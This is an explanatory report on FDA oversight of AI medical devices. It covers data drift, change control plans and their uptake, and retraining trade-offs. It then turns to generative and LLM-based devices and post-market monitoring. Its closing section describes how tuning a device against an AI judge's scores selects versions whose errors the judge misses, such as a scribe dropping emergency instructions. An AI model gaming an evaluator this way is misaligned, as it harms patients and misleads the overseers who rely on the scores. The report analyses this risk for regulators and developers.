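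Drift also makes test results harder to interpret. If a company updates its model and its test data together, a higher score may mean only that the new patients are easier to diagnose. FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measurements to separate these effects:

- **Learning:** the new model's score on the new data, minus the old model's score on the new data.
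- **Potential:** the old model's score on the old data, minus its score on the new data. This shows how much harder the new data are.
- **Retention:** the new model's average score on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones.

Suppose the old model scores 0.80 on the old data and 0.72 on the new data, and the new model scores 0.79 on the new data. The old model's score drops by 0.08 on the new data (potential), and the new model scores 0.07 higher than the old one on that data (learning), so the update has recovered most of the performance lost to drift. The headline score falls by only 0.01, from 0.80 to 0.79, which makes the new model look slightly worse.

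The team tried this on chest X-rays, simulating changes in the mix of patients and X-ray equipment. When the mix changed gradually, the models learned roughly as much as the new data required and kept their accuracy on the older data. In a simulation with faster changes, the highest score came from a test set on which the previous model also did well. These measurements help explain a result, but they don't include a passing score or limit the chance of a wrong approval. They are the scientists' own research, not FDA policy.

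A company has to detect drift before it can respond to it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends formal tests for changes in the patients and for falls in the model's accuracy. Falls in accuracy are difficult to test for in autonomous products because usually nobody checks their negative results. A fall in sensitivity could go unnoticed unless the company pays for specialists to examine a sample of the people the software cleared.

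### Which safeguards the FDA asks for

Four safeguards follow from this research. The FDA's December 2024 guidance covers them unevenly.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | The FDA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline | Small losses that add up | Companies should compare each version with both the original and the latest |
| Fresh test data | Updates that suit only the test patients | Companies should explain how they will renew their data and limit what developers learn from reuse, but there is no maximum number of uses |
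| A limit on total error | Wrong approvals by luck | Companies choose their own statistical tests, and the FDA sets no overall limit |
| Rollback | Lasting harm from a bad version that passed | The FDA asks whether the company can return to the previous version |

The recommended comparison with both the original and the latest version would stop the decline from 87% to 77% in the example above, but it would not protect improvements. Suppose updates raise the sensitivity from 87% to 93%, and later versions then lose a point at a time. The product could fall to 85%, because each version would be within 2 points of the latest one and no more than 2 points below the original. To prevent this, the company would have to compare each new version with the best one so far, or with every approved version, as Feng, Emerson and Simon propose.

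Accuracy can also drift down as the patient population changes, and comparing a new version with the original won't reveal this. If the original system detects only 82% of cases among today's patients, a new version that detects 80% is still within the margin. A plan therefore also needs a minimum accuracy that doesn't depend on any earlier version, like the fixed thresholds in Fibresolve's test.

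A plan could easily limit the total chance of a wrong approval. For example, it could allow ten updates, test each at an error rate of 0.5%, and require a new submission after the tenth. The total chance of a wrong approval would then be at most 5%, and the FDA would regularly review how the product had changed. The company would need larger tests, but that seems reasonable for an autonomous system.

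## How many change plans exist and what the public can see of them

Most AI devices have no change plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked at the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorized plan. Other counts give a share up to three times as high, partly because the FDA's records on plans are inconsistent.

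### How many AI devices there are

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995 and had 1,430 entries at the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 came through 510(k) clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, counted another 81 authorizations in the first quarter of 2026 and 86 in the second in its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). That makes about 1,600 by July 2026.

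Totals published around that time are lower, probably because the FDA updates its list only periodically. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives about 1,450, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give more than 1,500 as of June.

Each entry on the list is an authorization, and one product can have several. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, reports 870 separate devices across 1,080 radiology entries. Radiology makes up nearly 80% of the list, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

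The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms or by checking their classification, as AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* explains. The list could therefore miss a device whose maker avoids those terms.

### How many have a plan

Change plans are hard to count from the FDA's list. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, the list's columns cover the decision date, submission number, device, company, review panel and product code. None shows whether a device has a plan, so researchers have to look up the device in another FDA database or read its summary.

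Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases. Carvalho (2025), in *JMIR AI*, reports 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, among 53 devices of all kinds. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the FDA summaries by hand and found 28 plans in 2024 alone. Innolitics, a consultancy, used AI to identify the devices for its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) and then spot-checked the results. The review presents its count as covering the full year, but its monthly figures stop in November.

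| Source | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | Up to the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | January to November 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10.2% |
| Innolitics | April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14.0% |

These figures can't all be right, because 28 plans in 2024 and 30 in 2025 would bring the total for 2023 to 2025 to at least 58, not 43. The database is the more likely source of the error. *Evaluating Transparency* had to resolve discrepancies between the database and the summaries for nine of 34 radiology devices with plans. The records for Cardiac Guidance, formerly Caption Guidance, conflict in the same way.

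The 16.7% for 2024 is probably too high, however, because it seems to be based on an incomplete list of devices. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports 331 AI authorizations in 2025, which leaves 463 of the 794 for 2023 and 2024 together. Almarie and colleagues call their 168 devices for 2024 a record, but if that were right, the two years could total at most 336. If the FDA authorized about 230 AI devices in 2024, roughly half of the 463, then 28 plans would be 12%.

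The best estimate is therefore that 10% to 15% of new AI devices since 2024 have had a plan. The share for 2023 to 2025 is lower because the first plan in that period came only in the third quarter of 2023.

Radiology devices are less likely to have a plan than devices in other specialties. In 2024, 15 of the 125 radiology devices (12%) had one, compared with 13 of the 43 other devices (30%). In the second quarter of 2026, radiology had 59 of the 86 authorizations but only about half of the plans.

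Nearly all AI devices with change plans reached the market through 510(k) clearance, as most AI devices do. All 12 authorizations with plans in that quarter were 510(k)s, and neither of the two De Novo devices had a plan.

### Why so few companies use them

Lawyers at an industry meeting in May 2025 warned companies not to underestimate how long a plan takes to write (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs*). Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to obtaining a plan, since Dabek and colleagues found that both experienced and less experienced manufacturers had done so. They concluded that the barriers have not yet been identified.

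One possible reason is that the ordinary route can be quick, at least for changes that qualify for a special 510(k). Innolitics found 12 special 510(k)s in the second quarter of 2026, with a median review time of 29 days, compared with 170.5 days for traditional 510(k)s. Lunit, for example, used a special 510(k) for a version of its mammography software with a changed model and new outputs.

A company that expects to make one such change every two years would save about a month each time by having a plan, which may not justify the effort of writing one. A plan is worth much more to a company that retrains often or whose changes would need a traditional 510(k).

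The FDA has denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review. *Evaluating Transparency* treats the denial as a sign that the agency prefers change plans to exemptions. Companies with exempt devices would have had little use for a change plan.

### What companies changed before plans were common

In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how often companies updated AI devices under the ordinary rule. They grouped 567 FDA authorizations up to July 2023 into 416 devices. They counted an authorization as an update if the new device and its predicate both used AI, came from the same manufacturer and had the same product code.

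Companies had updated 101 of the 416 devices (24%) at least once. The median gap between an authorization and the next update was 17 months. Some devices had more than one kind of change.

| Kind of change | Devices |
|---|---|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Change outside the model, such as a new interface | 37 |
| Unspecified change to the model | 22 |
| New type of input | 21 |
| New model design | 13 |
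| Retraining on new data | 6 |
| New patient group | 5 |

Six devices, or 1.4% of the total, had a reported retraining. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 22 unspecified changes may have involved retraining and the study could not include changes that companies made without filing. Even if all 22 involved retraining, the share would be under 7%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that companies have a stronger financial incentive to add features they can advertise than to improve the original model. They also mention the cost of new data, computing and reliable diagnoses. A change plan removes the wait for the FDA but not these costs, so it may lead to less retraining than its supporters expect.

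### What authorized plans allow

Most planned changes for the 34 radiology devices in *Evaluating Transparency* involve retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and "algorithm optimization". Retraining and compatibility match types of change the FDA's guidance describes as suitable. "Algorithm optimization" is vague enough to include anything from a slightly different cut-off to a new network like Fibresolve's.

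One recent plan may go further. In June 2026, GE HealthCare announced that the FDA had cleared MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines parts of the body on scans to help radiation oncology teams plan treatment. The clearance includes a change plan, which the company says will help it extend the software's models to more regions of the body and more types of imaging (GE HealthCare, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software*, carried in Imaging Technology News).

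Outlining another organ is a new task for a model, so good results on the organs it already outlines are little evidence that it can outline the new one. GE HealthCare would need scans of each new region and expert outlines to compare with the software's. But the intended use can stay the same, because the software still produces outlines for treatment planning. If the FDA widely accepts this kind of change, plans will become more useful to companies, since new tasks were the most common update in the table above.

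DESKi's HeartFocus, like Caption Guidance, guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart. Although HeartFocus already had a change plan, DESKi, like Caption Health, still needed to make a new filing. It submitted a special 510(k) for another version, which the FDA cleared in June 2026.

Other devices with plans that the FDA cleared in that quarter look for signs of a type of heart disease in electrocardiograms, detect wheezing in lung recordings, and estimate the risk that breast cancer will spread. All three give their results to a clinician, who uses them with other information. None of the autonomous retinal systems appears to have a plan.

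FDA official Paulsen said around the time of the agency's December 2024 guidance that it had not authorized any adaptive (continuously learning) AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Retraining for a new hospital

Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects a model used at a new hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland.

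They trained a model on each hospital's images and tested it at the other two. They then retrained it on 5,000 images from one of those two and tested it again there and at the original hospital. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Trained at | Retrained for | Score at the new hospital | Score at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 to 0.867 | 0.853 to 0.688 |
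| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 to 0.835 | 0.853 to 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 to 0.821 | 0.878 to 0.717 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.782 to 0.850 | 0.878 to 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 to 0.809 | 0.835 to 0.739 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.645 to 0.883 | 0.835 to 0.691 |

Every time, retraining raised the score at the new hospital, by 0.075 on average, and lowered it at the original hospital, by 0.176 on average.

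The experiment probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers retrained each model only on images from the new hospital and did nothing to keep it accurate on the old ones. A company would do better to mix old and new images. The researchers also built these models themselves, and a commercial product trained on data from many hospitals may respond differently.

A company that tested its retrained model only on recent images from a new hospital would see an improvement and might release the new version everywhere, even if it performed worse at the hospitals that already use the product. A retraining plan should therefore require a test on data from those hospitals. The retention score proposed by Burgon and her FDA colleagues measures this loss of performance.

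Alternatively, the company could give each hospital its own version, which the FDA's guidance allows in a plan. The loss at Stanford would then not matter, because only Boston would use the version retrained for Boston. But the company would have to test and monitor a separate model for each hospital.

### What the public documents contain

Dabek and colleagues also checked what public documents disclose about each plan. Eglovitch reports these results:

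- 90% list the planned changes.
- 83% mention a protocol for making and testing them.
- 74% explain how the company will notify users.
- 72% mention an assessment of the plan's impact.

About 72% contain all four elements, but a summary can mention a protocol without giving the score a new version must reach, as Fibresolve's does.

*Evaluating Transparency* scored each summary more strictly, on eight points drawn from the FDA's guidance, and the results were less favorable. Scores ranged from zero to eight and averaged five. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or stated how much drift would trigger retraining.

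Even the original version's performance is often unclear. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 49 of their 168 summaries. Those measures don't suit some products, such as software that removes noise from images, but outsiders need some performance figure for the original version to judge whether an update made it better or worse.

Companies have commercial reasons to disclose little. A detailed list of planned changes would show competitors which features to expect, and a description of the training method could help them copy it. The FDA's guidance lets companies leave such trade secrets out of the public summary.

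These reasons are weaker for the pass marks, because a competitor gains little from knowing that a rival's sensitivity must stay above 85%. A hospital could use that number to decide whether to accept automatic updates. IMVARIA published its margin and thresholds for Fibresolve, so disclosure is at least possible.

### Who learns that a change has happened

Users usually find out about a change from the company. Among plans with a public notification method, 70% use the labeling or instructions, 33% a message in the software, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. More than half use at least two methods. A clinic that doesn't reread the instructions after each update could miss a change that the company announces only there.

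People who don't use a product may never learn that it was changed under a plan, because the FDA's databases record submissions and such a change doesn't require one. By contrast, when Eyenuk changed EyeArt under the ordinary rule, the FDA published a summary with accuracy figures for the old and new versions.

Change plans make updates quicker but also harder to study. Wu and colleagues could count updates only because companies had filed them. If most companies used plans, a similar count would miss many retrained models.

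Japan's scheme for preapproved changes, known as IDATEN, has been in force since 2020. After the regulator confirms a company's plan, the company must still notify the regulator before making each planned change. The FDA's guidance includes no such step. A short notice would add little work for a company that has already documented its tests, and the FDA could publish it.

### Whether anyone would notice a slow decline

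The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in its MAUDE database. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis by Babic and others, who found 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device. Babic and his co-authors judged the system insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. Data drift does not count as an adverse event, so companies do not have to report it.

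If an autonomous retinal system's sensitivity fell from 87% to 82%, it would miss 18 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 13. Each extra miss would look like the 13 that the FDA had already accepted, and the patient might not know about it for years. To detect the decline, someone would have to compare the software's results with reliable diagnoses for a large group of patients, because individual reports wouldn't show it.

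Recalls are more visible, but they tend to follow faults that someone has noticed. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices authorized through November 2024. Researchers linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

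The study provides little evidence about change plans because few of those devices had one. Even for a device with a plan, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had released the recalled version under that plan.

Companies could detect some problems earlier by checking whether their patients have changed. Afdideh and colleagues tested this with real sepsis data from two hospitals. Their software compared 34 measurements in each new batch of patients with those in a reference group from the first hospital. With batches of at least 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms about new batches from the first.

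This method doesn't require diagnoses, so it would suit autonomous products, whose negative results usually go unchecked. But it detects only changes in the patients' data, which may or may not reduce accuracy. It can't detect changes in how those data relate to the disease. A switch from one hospital to another is also more abrupt than the gradual drift that is likely in one clinic.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress later told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices, within 90 days of the 2026 appropriations becoming law. For devices with change plans, the FDA could start more simply by making publication of test results a condition of authorizing the plan, since companies already have to test each new version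 and keep the results.

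## Generative AI devices and changes the manufacturer does not control

A company with a change plan has to test each new version of its device before releasing it, so it has to know when the device changes. With generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, the company may not know. Manufacturers can build such devices on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that often belongs to another company. If that company updates the model, the device can change without the manufacturer doing anything.

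### UpDoc and its fixed protocol

On June 25, 2026, the California company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. A large language model is a generative model that learns from huge amounts of text. The FDA had granted the clearance, K253281, on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the filing.

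UpDoc is for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by voice, chat or keypad, and the software tells them how much insulin to take next. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that the software computes each dose from a treatment plan set by a healthcare provider. The provider chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The conversational part, the UpDoc Agent, collects the data and delivers the instructions.

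Neither the decision summary nor UpDoc's 510(k) summary mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* relies partly on UpDoc's patents, in which a language model handles the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm determines the dose. The cleared product may differ from the patents. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, UpDoc described a system in January 2024 that was built on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google. The FDA documents don't identify the models in the cleared version.

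The provider supervises the treatment but does not approve each dose. The 510(k) summary, which the FDA published with its clearance letter, describes several safeguards. By default, the software changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time. It can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and repeated reductions trigger a provider review. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

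These safeguards depend on the conversation producing correct data. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150. A reading of 115 is within a typical target range of 80 to 130, but 150 is above it, so the protocol could correctly compute an increase the patient doesn't need. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect of one such mistake. UpDoc states that its software does not interpret symptoms and only records whether they are present. But deciding whether "I feel wobbly" counts as a symptom of low blood sugar requires interpretation.

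UpDoc submitted results from software, cybersecurity and usability tests to the FDA, but no clinical study. IntuitionLabs reports that the company's founders had earlier led a randomized trial at Stanford that tested a voice assistant for adjusting insulin.

The FDA cleared the device with a change plan that covers default settings and clinical definitions, more types of insulin, more dosing features, changes to the interface (including new languages), and new ways to enter data. (The decision summary refers to six categories but lists these five, and UpDoc's summary also has five.) Every change must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning that the same data always produce the same dose. The software must pass 100% of its automated tests, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly.

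These pass marks are unusually clear for a public summary, and they suit a program that does arithmetic. A language model's replies in a conversation would be much harder to test this way, because many different replies can be acceptable. None of the five categories covers replacing the language model, so UpDoc would have to apply the ordinary rule on changes to do that, unless the full plan differs from the summaries.

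The FDA may not consider UpDoc a generative AI device. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized a generative AI device, and the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion. The FDA most likely sees the dose calculator as the regulated function and the conversation as a way to enter data. UpDoc is therefore a useful precedent for keeping a language model out of the clinical decision, but a weak one for letting it make that decision.

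A device built on a foundation model isn't necessarily generative. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists two Aidoc products, cleared in early 2026, that prioritize CT scans and are described in their FDA summaries as "foundation model-based". Software that flags a scan as urgent has a fixed set of possible results, so a company can measure its sensitivity and specificity in the usual way.

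### Why a list of permitted changes fits generative AI poorly

A change plan must list specific changes and a test for each. IDx-DR receives four photographs and returns one of two results, while a medical chatbot can receive any sentence a patient writes and answer in countless ways. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that this range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

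A generative model may also answer the same question differently each time, even if nobody has changed it, so one good answer is weak evidence that the device is safe. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every 200 attempts. Testers who ask the question once have a 99.5% chance of missing the problem. They would have to ask it about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer.

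The limits of intended use are also harder to enforce. An app might explain blood test results in general terms, but advise stopping a medicine after several questions from a worried patient. A manufacturer can't tell from the description of a change whether a chatbot will stay within its intended use, because a new model could give advice that the old one did not.

Generative devices also have many parts that can change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the underlying model, the prompts (standing instructions to the model), the way the device looks up information, the guardrails that block unsuitable answers, and the user interface. A manufacturer may want to adjust a prompt as soon as it sees a bad answer, but can't know the new wording in advance.

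Updates by the owner of the foundation model are the hardest case. If the owner updates the model on its own servers, patients may be using the new version before the device manufacturer has tested it or heard about it.

### The FDA's discussion paper and its two axes

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency says it is not proposing any change in policy or telling companies what evidence to submit, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

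The FDA suggests assessing each function of a device on two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone to act, such as by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action by itself.

The other axis measures how bad the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising a patient on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Among functions that act by themselves, prescribing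 antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

This scale does not measure autonomy in diagnosis. IDx-DR diagnoses autonomously, but it would probably count as directing action because a doctor still has to act on its result.

The FDA would judge how directive a function is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction would not make it less directive. The agency also asks whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer. For software that sends people to urgent care, it would count both missed referrals and unnecessary ones. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department never misses an emergency, but it wastes patients' and staff's time, and people may stop trusting it.

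The two axes describe risk sensibly, but companies can't yet use them to plan a study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The agency also doesn't specify which generative functions are medical devices.

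### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for generative devices, similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Schools and boards can't test doctors on every possible patient, so they examine a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise new doctors in practice, and keep assessing them later. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, including its prompts and guardrails, rather than the foundation model alone.

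The evaluation would begin with benchmarking, a large set of standard tests run without patients. The FDA proposes ten elements in four groups, and a company would use those relevant to its device.

| Group | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's scope, and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and clear communication |
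| Generalizability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions, and for different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning several steps, noticing errors in other software, and getting human approval before irreversible actions |

The last group is for agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA would also want clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches, each more rigorous than the one before:

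1. Run the device on stored questions or records from real patients.
2. Run it alongside real care but hide its outputs from staff and patients. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its outputs in real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need the last of these.

If a question has no single correct answer, the company could compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A device that only matches the median clinician gives worse answers than half of clinicians, but it could still help patients who would otherwise get no advice. Digital Health Insights questions how this standard would fit with liability for harm and whether it would reassure patients.

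The comparison with doctors has another weakness. Examiners can assume that a doctor who knows the signs of a heart attack will recognize them when a patient describes them in different words, but a language model may not, so the tests with reworded questions are essential. A foundation model can also change overnight, much faster than a doctor's knowledge does.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, and that the new names may confuse them. Her more serious objection is that the FDA does not discuss how a company should define what its device must do, although the pass marks have to come from that definition. If the requirement were to "give good advice about chest pain", for example, the company would first have to decide which advice counts as good and how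 often the device may fail to give it.

### Repeating the tests after a change

Premarket test results would serve as a baseline, and the manufacturer would repeat the same tests after a change to the model, a prompt or a guardrail. The FDA is considering a range of procedures for such changes, from documenting the change in the manufacturer's quality system to getting authorization before making it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A predetermined change control plan is one possible mechanism.

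A plan of this kind would depend less on its list of changes and more on a list of abilities the device must keep. This would suit generative AI because the same tests can apply whatever part of the device has changed. But the FDA currently recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, so the agency would have to revise that advice.

An overall score would not be enough to judge an update, because it can stay the same while the device becomes more dangerous. For example, a device could score 90% on a 2,000-question benchmark both before and after an update that corrected 100 old mistakes and introduced 100 new ones. If the new mistakes concern emergencies, the update is harmful. The plan would therefore need separate pass marks for the most dangerous situations, and the company would have to examine every answer that got worse.

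Benchmarks also lose value over time. The FDA warns that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative, too easy for current models, or already in a model's training data. Private questions avoid some of these problems, but a manufacturer that tests another company's model on that company's servers has to send the company the questions. The contract would have to prevent the company from using them for training.

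### When another company updates the model

The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate updates to a foundation model they don't control. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate advance notice of updates and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model. A fixed version is the best protection because it lets the manufacturer test a new version before any patient uses it. This works only while the model's owner keeps the old version running, so the contract should also state how long that will be.

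Innolitics has also suggested repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced updates. This would reveal a large change within a day, but it could easily miss a small or rare problem, as the example of the 600 repeated questions shows. Patients would also use the new version until the test ran.

The FDA also needs information about the foundation model that the device manufacturer may not have, so it suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's owner would give the agency confidential information about its design, training data, known failures, guardrails and commitments to announce updates. With the owner's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a practice in drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can give the FDA its recipe without revealing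 it to the drug company.

A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. The main doubt is whether model owners would take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. An owner that mainly sells a general-purpose model may gain little from helping a few medical customers. A commitment to announce updates would not give the manufacturer time to test them unless the owner also agreed to delay their release.

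### Reactions so far

The FDA will accept comments until October 19, 2026, so the public record is still incomplete. Several interested parties gave their views to MedTech Dive.

Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praised the paper and argued that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules, or hasty restrictions after someone misused the technology. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, said that many companies are sticking to products that don't need FDA review until the agency clarifies what it wants. Clearer rules might therefore help these companies more than lighter ones would.

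Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring after release and considers current standards too loose. She says vendors are responsible for keeping their products working, but in her experience "that's not always happening". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The paper does little to address that concern because it covers only software that is already a medical device.

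The American Hospital Association raised the issue before the paper appeared, telling the FDA in a letter described by 24x7 that some risks of adaptive AI may emerge only after deployment and that monitoring has gaps.

Officials have committed to little. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device center, said in announcing the paper that the agency wanted an approach that protects patients and could serve as a model for other regulators (FDA). The department's spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance". That guidance could take a long time. Covington points out that the FDA's 2019 paper led to guidance only years later, and that companies learned the agency's policy from individual authorizations in the meantime. Companies may therefore learn more about the agency's policy from the first clearances of generative devices than from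 the discussion paper.

### Less evidence before marketing, more afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before marketing if the company monitors the device closely afterwards. The suggested monitoring methods are repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

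Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before release, and a small company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring covers the current version and the patients who use it, and it can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Innolitics' clients would benefit from a lighter burden, but the argument about unforeseen failures is sound.

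The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot program called TEMPO. Participating companies can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

The main argument against the exchange is that patients face the risk before anyone has measured it. The exchange also depends on companies monitoring their devices well once they have permission to sell them. More than two years after the FDA required a follow-up study of Fibresolve, no results are public. Lenz writes that the FDA's device center has offered this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to use it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

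The FDA's capacity is another limit. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, cites former commissioner Robert Califf, who said that the agency could not oversee AI on its own after it reaches the market. Paragon proposes inspecting deployed devices when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their outputs. It would add these inspections to premarket review and does not present them as a reason to weaken that review.

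How well each kind of evidence works depends on how common an error is. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year.

| Harmful answers | Expected in a test of 2,000 conversations before marketing | Expected in a monthly review of 1,000 real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | 20 | 10 a month |
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 0.2 | 1 every ten months |

The premarket test would almost certainly catch the common error before it harmed any patient, but it would probably miss the rare one. Monitoring would find it eventually, but by the time reviewers saw their first example, the chatbot would typically have given about 80 harmful answers. This assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful answer they read.

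Monitoring is therefore useful for finding rare errors, but it is a poor substitute for tests that would reveal common ones. Accepting less evidence at the start in return for monitoring is easiest to defend for functions where a mistake does little harm and the company can quickly restore an earlier version. For advice on chest pain or insulin, shadow deployment looks like a better compromise, because the company can learn how the device handles real patients before anyone relies on it. If the FDA did accept less initial evidence, it would need the power to stop sales when the monitoring data failed to arrive.

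### AI judges that choose the updates

Clinicians can't read a million conversations, so companies increasingly use another AI model to grade the outputs. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. For premarket tests, it expects the people who grade a device's answers to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer, and it would expect the same of an AI grader. Innolitics favors AI grading because clinicians could grade 1,000 reports to prepare an AI judge, which would then grade the rest.

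Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that the effect of a judge's mistakes depends on what the judge is used for. If it only measures how a device performs, its mistakes make the measurement less accurate. If a company uses its scores to choose a prompt or train a model, the judge becomes part of the treatment patients receive. The company will then tend to select versions whose errors the judge fails to detect, and scores can keep rising while care fails to improve or even gets worse.

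In one example, an AI scribe writes up a patient's visit but leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. An evaluator whose criteria don't include follow-up instructions may approve the note. If the company then keeps the prompt with the highest scores, such omissions could become more common.

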